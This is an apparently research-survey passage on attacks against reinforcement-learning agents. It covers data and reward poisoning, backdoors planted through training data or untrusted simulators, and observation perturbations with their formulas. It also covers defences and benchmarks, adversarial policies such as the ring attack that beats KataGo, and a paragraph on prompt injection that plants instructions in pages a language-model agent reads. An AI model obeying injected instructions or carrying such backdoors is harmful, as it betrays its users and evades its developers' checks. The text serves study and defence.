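Agents trained by meta-learning can also update themselves after each change. Gradient-based meta-learning searches for starting parameters $\theta$ from which a small adjustment, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L(\theta)$, produces a good policy for new conditions. Here $L$ measures the policy's error on a little recent experience, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

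Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, tested meta-learning in RoboSumo, a simulated contest between robots. When agents had only a few episodes to adapt, meta-learning was much more efficient than the simpler methods tested. Meta-learning agents still need enough time to practise between changes, and the changes need to resemble those in training. Results can vary widely, as they did for the two meta-learning agents in the NetSecGame test.

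### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Methods that update a neural network while it is in use work only if the network can still learn. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in that ability after long training. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses skills it already had.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the networks had to tell photographs of two kinds of object apart. They classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

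The same researchers then trained a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, to walk while they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change and got worse with each later change. When they kept the friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive. An agent's own learning changes the situations it encounters, so its training data can shift even in a fixed environment.

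Two remedies largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt. One adds a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small. The other, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets a tiny share of little-used units to new random values. Dohare and colleagues combined it with a slight penalty on large parameters, because its performance was otherwise very sensitive to the settings.

Larger networks appear to delay plasticity loss. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) cycled language models repeatedly through training on eight languages, and after each cycle tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, lasted longer but eventually declined too. The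 delay grew more slowly than model size. Plasticity loss also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found much less plasticity loss when one task blended gradually into the next, so experiments with sudden switches may exaggerate the problem for systems that face slow drift. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder of three simulated control tasks, and helped more as observations became noisier. In the most difficult noisy conditions, though, unstable value estimates caused more failures than gradual plasticity loss did. Researchers have linked plasticity loss to inactive units, growing parameters and other symptoms, but its precise cause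 is still unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025).

### When an attacker supplies the lessons

In a hostile setting, a policy is vulnerable whether it is frozen or still learning. An opponent can study a frozen policy, find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly, as MaNa did against AlphaStar. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may correct the weakness, but its opponent then influences the experience it learns from.

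The guarantees for changing environments do not resolve this dilemma. Wei and Luo, for example, assume that the environment fixes all its reward functions before learning starts, so they cannot depend on what the agent does. Mao and colleagues apply their method to an opponent, but only one that changes slowly. A real attacker can respond to the agent and choose its own pace. If it knows how a change detector works, it might provoke false alarms to make the agent discard what it has learned, or change its behaviour too slowly to set off an alarm.

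*Data poisoning* means altering the experience from which an agent learns, and *reward poisoning* means altering its rewards. The attacker may only want the policy to perform badly. A *backdoor* is harder to notice because the policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. TrojDRL, an early attack described in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), adds the trigger to some training observations and alters the rewards to favor the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present. Ordinary training then makes the agent more likely to take that action when the trigger appears and leaves the rest of the policy largely intact. Later attacks alter far fewer examples by targeting the states that most influence learning.

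These attacks need access to the rewards, but *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) demonstrates an attack called Daze that does not. The attacker instead controls the simulator in which a developer trains the policy. Daze matched earlier methods in tasks with a fixed list of actions and did better in tasks with continuous actions, both in how reliably the trigger worked and in how well the agent performed without it. The backdoors also carried over to real robots, which behaved dangerously when triggered and otherwise worked well. A developer who tests such a policy without the trigger has little reason to suspect it, and freezing the policy preserves the backdoor.

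An agent that adapts through context is also vulnerable, even though its parameters are fixed. If an attacker can write to its memory or stage misleading events, the agent may draw the wrong conclusions about its environment and act on them. Run and Ding list this *context poisoning* among the open problems in their field.

Developers can also replace a frozen policy from time to time. According to Dohare and colleagues, the most common way to take in a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train another from scratch. This restores plasticity and gives developers time to inspect the data. However, longer intervals between updates give the environment more time to change and an opponent more time to exploit any weakness it has found in the frozen policy.

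## What can an attacker do by corrupting what an agent observes?

An *observation attack* alters what an agent observes without changing the true state, so the agent chooses a reasonable action for a situation it is not in. The idea came from image recognition, where researchers had known since 2013 that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Policies that play video games from the screen use the same kind of network.

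### The first attacks on game-playing agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked policies for four Atari games, among them Pong and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The attack used the network's gradient to find, for each pixel, the direction of change that would make the policy's preferred action less probable. It then moved every pixel by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

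$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the preferred action, and $J$ a loss that rises as $y$ becomes less probable. Changing one pixel has almost no effect on the output, but more than 28,000 such changes push it in the same direction.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the attack often cut a policy's score by half or more. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness and would round away a change this small, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers on their way into the network. Another version made large changes to only a few pixels and did the most damage for the same total change. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one.

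The attacks also worked against policies whose internals the attacker could not inspect. Huang and colleagues used one policy to compute the changes to the observations, then applied them to another policy that had learned the same game from a different random start or with a different algorithm. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target, but in most games the damage was still large.

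### Choosing the moment and the destination

These attacks altered every frame and treated each one as a separate picture. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the fact that an agent makes a sequence of decisions, some of which matter far more than others. In Pong, a wrong move costs nothing while the ball is far from the paddle. Their attacker therefore measured how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst,

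$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s),$$

and altered the image only when $c(s)$ passed a threshold. Across five Atari games, this reduced the reward as much as a constant attack did while striking a quarter as often. Rarer strikes are also harder to detect.

The same researchers showed that an attacker can steer an agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. They trained a second network to predict future frames. At each step, the attacker used this network to compare 2,000 possible sequences of actions and picked the one predicted to end nearest the target state. The attacker then altered the current image so that the agent took the first action in that sequence, and planned again from the state the agent reached. More than 70 per cent of these attempts succeeded. The attack requires a good predictor of the environment and access to the policy, which are hard to get outside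 a video game.

### A model of the attack

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave such attacks a common mathematical form, the *state-adversarial MDP*. The true state is $s$. The attacker shows the agent $\nu(s)$ instead, which it must choose from an allowed set $B(s)$. The agent acts on what it sees, with probabilities $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, and the environment moves on from the true state $s$. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which no number differs from its true value by more than $\varepsilon$. (In a robust MDP, by contrast, the transition probabilities are uncertain and the agent sees the true state.)

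For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a) + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

From the attacker's side, this equation describes an ordinary MDP. The attacker's action is the false observation $\hat s$, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. The transition probabilities combine the victim's reaction to $\hat s$ with the environment's response to the victim. Finding the strongest attack is therefore a reinforcement-learning problem, and standard algorithms apply.

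A year later, the same group put this into practice by training a neural network as the attacker (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*). Training required running the victim repeatedly and recording its rewards, but not access to its gradients. On two simulated robots, the ant and HalfCheetah, an earlier strong attack had left the victim almost motionless, with less than a tenth of its usual reward. The learned attacker made it run backwards and collect a large negative reward.

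Part of this weakness would remain even with a better neural network. In a small grid world from the 2021 paper, the agent stores its policy in an exact table rather than a network. The attacker can shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent easily reaches its goal without the attack, but repeatedly walks into a trap with it. The policy is optimal when the agent knows its true position, but it doesn't allow for an error of even one square.

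An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but the best response to such an attacker can involve acting randomly. The 2020 paper gives a three-state example in which the attacker can disguise any state as any other. The usual optimal policy earns no reward there, while random actions, which the attacker cannot influence, earn some. There may also be no single policy that is best from every starting state.

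### How much reward is at risk?

An observation attack can do harm only by changing the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper turns this into a bound:

$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \;\le\; C \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad C = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, here the share of action probability that the attacker can move to other actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The constant contains the same squared term as the simulation lemma because in both cases a change at any step can affect the reward from all later steps.

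The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 19,800, although no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attacker can move less than about 0.5 per cent of the action probability in every state. For an agent that always takes its top-rated action, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useful only if the attacker can never change that action, in which case the agent loses nothing.

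### Defences and what each one guarantees

The bound suggests a *smoothness penalty*. During training, the algorithm looks for the allowed false observation that most changes the policy's action probabilities, and subtracts the size of that change from the objective. This favours policies that respond similarly to similar observations. The penalty alone does not provide a guarantee, because it covers only states the agent visits in training, while the bound depends on the largest change over all states.

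The penalty helped in experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2020). In Pong, a standard DQN agent scored 21, the maximum, but −21, the minimum, when an attack changed pixels by up to 1/255. An agent trained with the penalty scored 21 in both conditions. For a simulated humanoid, the strongest of five attacks reduced the return of a standard PPO policy from 5,271 to 884, but that of a policy trained with the penalty only from 6,624 to 6,074. The benefit was smaller for a one-legged robot called Hopper, whose return under attack rose from 734 to 1,403, still well below the 3,523 it earned without an attack. A simpler remedy, adding attacked images to half the training frames, failed in Pong, where the agent scored 10 without an attack and still scored −21 with one.

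A *certified bound* can prove that no allowed attack will change an agent's action. *Convex relaxation* computes such a bound by passing the whole range of allowed observations through the network layer by layer to find limits that the outputs cannot exceed. If the top action stays ahead everywhere within those limits, it is certified. For perturbations of up to 1/255, Zhang and colleagues certified every action in the Pong and Freeway episodes they tested, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. The attacks they tried did not lower the RoadRunner score either, so an action without a certificate may still be safe.

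Proving that an attacker cannot change certain actions does not usually certify the agent's reward. If every action in an episode is certified, as in Pong, the reward is certified too. But if the attacker might change even one action, the proof must cover the new path and every path that branches from it, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks. Any certificate also applies only to $B(s)$, the set of altered observations that the designers chose to consider.

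A third defence trains the agent against a learned attacker. In the 2021 paper, training alternates between improving the attacker and improving the agent, holding the other fixed each time. Unlike a penalty on single steps, this method accounts for long-term harm. It would give a worst-case guarantee only if training found the strongest attacker, which is not assured with a neural network. Memory also helps, as in other partially observable problems. In the grid world, the robust policy relied on the history of observations.

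Developers can also filter a policy's input without changing the policy itself. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) benchmarked such filters on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and Highway, a driving simulator. They combined six trained agents with four attack conditions and eight defence conditions (both counts include "none"), for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes. They averaged performance over five attack strengths, on a scale where the undefended agent scores 1.0 when it is not attacked.

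Several filters did more damage than the attacks. For a DQN agent in LunarLander, the basic gradient attack lowered the score to 0.79. A detector that replaced each flagged observation with the last unflagged one lowered it to −2.02, and rounding observations to 16 levels gave a score of 0.55. On Highway, the attacks did not affect an agent trained with SAC, but the same detector reduced its score to between 0.15 and 0.17.

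The most successful filter in LunarLander averaged the last three observations and raised a SAC agent's score under a multi-step attack from 0.59 to 0.75. The paper's summary calls this smoothing consistently strong, but on Highway it cut the SAC agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.54, perhaps because an average of past positions lags behind moving traffic. The attacks did not adapt to the filters, because the benchmark's software gives them access only to the policy. The harm that the filters caused by themselves does not depend on whether the attacks adapt.

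### Does robustness cost performance?

A policy that reacts less to its observations may perform worse when those observations are accurate. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured this loss in performance on four simulated robots. They trained 17 agents per method and tested the median agent with six attacks, two of which involved training attacking networks. The table gives returns without an attack and under the worst of the six.

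| Robot | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: worst attack | Training against the strongest attacker: no attack | Training against the strongest attacker: worst attack | BAR-PPO: no attack | BAR-PPO: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
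| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker made the agents much harder to break, but reduced their normal return by 32 to 72 per cent. Li and colleagues argue that this loss comes from the training process, not from the goal itself. If no allowed false observation changes which action is best, one policy can be optimal both with and without an attack, but gradient training often fails to find it. The strongest attacker sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those between a mediocre robust policy and a good one. Small changes to the mediocre policy then bring no improvement, and training stops. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended in a poor solution.

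Their own method, BAR-PPO, weakens the attacker by having it look for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities most, rather than the one that leads to the lowest reward. The method also mixes in ordinary training. This recovered nearly all the normal performance, and exceeded it on two robots, but BAR-PPO agents still lost between 34 and 64 per cent of their return under the worst attack.

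Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also weaken the attacker, but state by state. They give the example of a narrow bridge that an agent has to cross. In an open field, an attacker can hide almost everything and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes the task impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing at it. Their training attacks must therefore leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward at stake within reach:

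$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

Each $Q$ is the value that the best policy adapted to those conditions could still achieve. Setting $\alpha = 1$ allows the attack to do no lasting harm, and $\alpha = 0$ allows it to do the most harm it can. These values are unknown in practice, so a network estimates the damage an attack of a given strength would do in each state. The attacker then uses the greatest strength that meets the condition as a guide.

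The experiments used HalfCheetah, with three training runs per setting, and started from an agent that could already run. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust at about that strength and much less so at others. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. Training with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still across most strengths and kept more of the normal performance. The tests used only random and gradient-based attacks, and did not include a new attacker trained against the finished agent.

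### How hard did the testers try?

The strength of a learned attacker depends on training settings such as its learning rate. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained 432 versions of one attack against each of six defences and found little overlap between the most effective 5 per cent of settings for each. Settings that broke one defence often failed against another, so a tester who reuses a few familiar settings can conclude that an agent is robust when the attack was badly tuned.

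They then tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The table shows each agent's return without an attack and against the most damaging attacker.

| Defence | How it works | HalfCheetah: no attack / worst | Hopper: no attack / worst | Walker2d: no attack / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
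| Radial | Minimizes an upper limit on the training loss under attack | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | Trains against a learned attacker | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | Trains against a learned attacker that first picks a harmful action | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | Estimates worst-case value with an extra network | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
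| Advis | Estimates worst-case return from ordinary episodes | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

A method's results on one robot did not reliably predict its results on another. Radial lost less than 1 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah and more than 80 per cent on Walker2d. Andam and colleagues measured a worst return of −89 for WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 2,270 with the same limit on the attack. Andam and colleagues used more attackers, which may explain part of the gap, but they also tested each method without the additional smoothness penalty that earlier work had included.

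Advis, their own method, had the best worst case on all three robots. It uses *importance sampling*, which reuses episodes recorded under one policy to estimate the return of another. Certified limits show how improbable an attacker could make each good action, and how probable each bad one. The method then reweights the recorded return $R(\tau)$ of each episode $\tau$:

$$\hat J_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) R(\tau_i)$$

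If an attack could halve the probability of one action in a successful episode, that episode counts half as much in the estimate. The agent learns to keep this estimate high, without extra episodes or a second network. Products of many such probability ratios vary widely, so in practice the method uses short stretches of each episode and raises the attack strength gradually.

Advis also had the lowest normal return of the six on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d, so its robustness still came with lower performance. On Walker2d, its advantage over the smoothness penalty disappeared when the researchers averaged over more than the worst 2 per cent of attackers. They also chose each method's final settings using the full set of attackers, so the reported worst cases are probably somewhat optimistic.

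### Attacks that are not small

In the robot experiments, the attacker could usually change the rescaled sensor readings by at most 0.05 to 0.15. Limits this small are a reasonable model of sensor error or of an attacker who wants to avoid notice. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of a car that crashes into a wall because its satellite position is slightly wrong. An attacker in a conflict may have no reason to avoid notice, and so may make larger changes.

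*Jamming* drowns a signal in noise. If a jammed receiver gives the same useless reading everywhere, the agent cannot use that sensor to tell one state from another, and smoothing the policy does not restore the missing information. *Spoofing* sends a counterfeit signal, which can put a vehicle's estimated position hundreds of metres from its true one while every reading looks normal. Enlarging $B(s)$ to include such errors would make the smoothness penalty push the vehicle to act the same way at every position within hundreds of metres, whether or not there was a wall ahead. The argument that one policy can be both optimal and robust also fails, because it assumes that no false observation changes the best action, and a spoofer deliberately picks false positions that change it.

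A *decoy* falls outside the model because the attacker changes the true state, not the observation of it. A camera that photographs an inflatable tank records the scene correctly, but the system misidentifies the object. An opponent that moves in order to mislead a victim also changes the true state. A certificate that covers small changes to the image gives no protection against a decoy, since the attack works without altering the image.

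An agent facing large attacks needs information that the attacker does not control. If a vehicle's reported position jumps by 300 metres in a second, the report conflicts with its speed sensor, and a policy with memory could learn to distrust it. A spoofer that shifts the position slowly is harder to detect. An inertial sensor, which measures the vehicle's motion without outside signals, can help until its errors build up. Limits on how many sensors an attacker can corrupt, or for how long, may therefore describe such threats better than a small bound $\varepsilon$ on the change to every reading.

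Language-model agents, whose observations are text, face a similar problem. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker needs no access to the model, and the rest of the page can remain accurate. A small $\varepsilon$ has no clear meaning for text, since one added sentence can change what the agent should do, and a useful agent has to respond to such changes when they are genuine. The agent must instead judge whose instructions to follow, although the user's request and text from strangers reach the model in the same input. An injected instruction can also affect many steps, as in the steering attack on Atari agents, because it can send the agent to other pages the attacker has written.

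## How can a weak opponent beat a very strong agent?

An attacker can influence what a victim observes without tampering with its sensors. For example, another driver on the road or the other player in a game can do this by changing how they act. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one particular agent fail, using only legal actions in the environment they share. An opponent with such a policy may be bad at the game in general and still beat an agent that beats everyone else.

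### The guard and the two doors

A guard can check one of two doors each night, and an intruder comes through one of them. In training, the intruder uses door A on 80 per cent of nights. A guard who always checks door A catches 80 per cent of intrusions, the best possible result against this intruder. But an intruder who learns the guard's habit will use door B, and the guard will then catch nobody.

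If the guard checks door A with probability $p$ and the intruder uses it with probability $q$, the chance of a catch is

$$C(p,q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. The intruder's best response is to use whichever door the guard checks less often, so the guard's worst-case chance of catching the intruder is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is highest at $p = 1/2$, where the guard catches 50 per cent of intrusions whatever the intruder does. If the intruder also chooses each door half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and the pair of strategies is an *equilibrium*. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when each faces its best response. Always checking door A has an exploitability of 50 percentage points, because an intruder who uses door B is never caught, while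 the equilibrium strategy catches half of intrusions.

If the intruder never adapts, the random guard's guarantee comes with a lower catch rate, 50 per cent of intrusions instead of 80. A guard can compromise by checking door A on three nights out of four, which catches 65 per cent in training and at least 25 per cent against any intruder.

The same choice arises in poker. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent trained to profit from its opponents' mistakes. Some of its training opponents are fixed policies that are weak by design, so it learns to exploit their habits. It also trains against strong agents and past versions of itself, which is meant to keep its play sound against opponents without such habits.

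In a larger game, an attacker can look for a best response by reinforcement learning. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is frozen, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

$$P_{\text{adv}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's action and $a_v$ the victim's. As with observation attacks, the attacker then faces an ordinary MDP. Standard algorithms rarely find the exact best response in a large game, so the attacker's success gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

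### Humanoids that won lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat strong agents, called victims, in games between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers then kept the victims fixed and trained each adversary for 20 million steps, which took about 8 hours on four processor cores. Each adversary could play against its victim but had no access to the victim's network.

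An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of episodes, while the adversary stopped it in 86 per cent. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the adversary never touched it.

To find out why, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner then won 99 per cent of episodes against the same adversary. Hiding an ordinary blocker hurt the runner, raising the blocker's success rate from 47 to 78 per cent. Observing its opponent normally helped the runner, but the adversary's posture made those observations harmful.

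The odd posture does not fully explain the failure. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of episodes in this game and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30 to 50 per cent in a penalty shootout. The random opponent also made activity in the victims' networks almost as unusual as the adversary did. A monitor that looked only for unusual activity would therefore struggle to distinguish harmless odd behaviour from an attack.

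The attack did not always work. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of episodes, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when both wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controlled only 15 of the numbers in the victim's observations, compared with 24 for a humanoid. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

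### The attack on KataGo

These victims were not especially strong players, so a much better agent might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learned by self-play and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Without search, its network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, called visits, it is far stronger than any person.

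The adversary could only place stones or pass, as any player can. The researchers assumed that an attacker could run a frozen copy of KataGo and query its network about any position, but not read the network's parameters. They changed AlphaZero's training method in several ways:

1. The adversary plays against the frozen victim instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
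2. When the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it queries KataGo's network and samples a reply from the probabilities. An ordinary search would assume that KataGo chooses moves as the adversary does.
3. The adversary starts with random parameters, which encourages it to explore odd strategies.
4. A random player would lose every game against the full program, so the adversary first meets early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version, and later to versions with more search.

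This method first exposed a weakness in how KataGo ended games. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were lost and award the area to KataGo. Under the computer rules used in the test, however, empty space counts only if it borders stones of a single colour, so the stray stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent and passed, and the adversary then passed and won. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against the network without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

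*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness because the trick fails under human scoring. But KataGo had trained more often under the computer rules, where the trick works, than under any others. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that stopped it from passing too early, and the adversary then lost every game. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and this adversary found a more serious weakness.

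This second adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired network when that network played without search. It also won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, and most games when KataGo used 10 million. Training it took just under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo and less than 2 per cent as many games. If the two sides played each colour equally often, an equilibrium strategy would have won at least half the games against any opponent. KataGo won 2.7 per cent of the 1,000 games, so its exploitability was at least about 47 percentage points, almost as high as that of the guard who always checks door A.

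### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, and a player who fills an opposing group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board. Players have to notice when a large group is in danger of being surrounded and connect it to safer stones in time.

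The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring and then surrounded it. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, describes a typical game in *Game analysis*, on the project's website:

- By move 9, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90 per cent. The adversary had played poor moves from the start.
- From move 20, the adversary built a small group that looked lost. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined into a ring.
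- From move 74, the adversary slowly enclosed the ring from outside, so that it had enemy stones on both sides.
- Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the necessary move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape.

In another game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91 per cent to below 1 per cent between one of its turns and the next. It then rose to about 99 per cent twice before the adversary captured the ring.

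The group's ring shape seems to mislead the network. The researchers prepared pairs of positions in which a tiny change, sometimes to a single stone, broke the ring but left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can go round and count the same liberties again. Such a method is natural for KataGo's convolutional network to learn, because each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. But *Vision transformer* reports that a Go program with a different kind of network, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, also lost to the attack, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

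The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a weak Go player. A member of the research team who was new to Go beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. When the researchers let the public play it online, it settled at about the level of a beginner after more than 2,300 games. This weakness is evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific blind spot in KataGo, rather than by playing better Go.

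The attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo, although its search still modelled the opponent as KataGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People could use the strategy more flexibly. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used the strategy against several more top programs.

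### Why self-play did not prevent it

Self-play can fail to protect against such attacks, even though each player constantly faces an opponent trained to beat it. In the two-door example, if the guard always checks door A, the intruder switches to door B. The guard then switches to door B, and the intruder goes back to door A. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the strategies repeat in a cycle, and every one of them is fully exploitable.

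Some idealized forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium. In *fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. But the proof assumes exact best responses, and it applies to the average over all rounds, not the latest strategy. KataGo's training instead makes small adjustments to one network from a limited number of games, and people use the resulting network rather than an average of all its predecessors.

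Self-play also rarely produces large rings in real danger, so the network learns little about them. Wu estimates that they arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. Both players also misjudge rings in the same way, so neither has much reason to give up most of the board to surround one.

A strong player is unlikely to find the attack through small changes to its strategy, because half an encirclement gives up points and captures nothing. The general problem, described in Gleave and colleagues' paper on the humanoids, is that self-play can settle in a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change but a very different strategy would win. The Go adversary could find such a strategy because it started from random play and had a fixed target. Even so, it needed about 200 million training steps to beat KataGo's network reliably without search, and another 300 million to beat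 it with 4,096 visits.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. This circle is an exception to some researchers' earlier argument that in games such as Go, stronger players beat weaker ones more consistently as skill rises. A DeepMind team working separately trained an adversary that won 65 per cent of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits. The copy's strength was probably between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman. The two results suggest that the weakness comes from the way both programs were trained, not from faults in one of them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, later defences have made KataGo harder to beat but have not removed the weakness.

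### Attacks by bystanders

In these attacks, the adversary was the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a third party with no role in the victim's task can also make the victim fail. They tested this in small battles in the video game StarCraft II and in a simple driving simulator. In the battles, the victims fought units controlled by the game's built-in program, while the attacker controlled neutral units that could not directly harm the victims.

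A neutral attacker does not know the victims' reward, so it cannot learn by maximizing the opposite of that reward. Its training instead rewarded outcomes that lead to failure, such as damage to the victims or delays to their task. The attacker also could not observe the whole environment while training, so a second network used the attacker's observations to estimate how much each step contributed to the final result. Training adjusted these estimates until they added up to the episode's known outcome.

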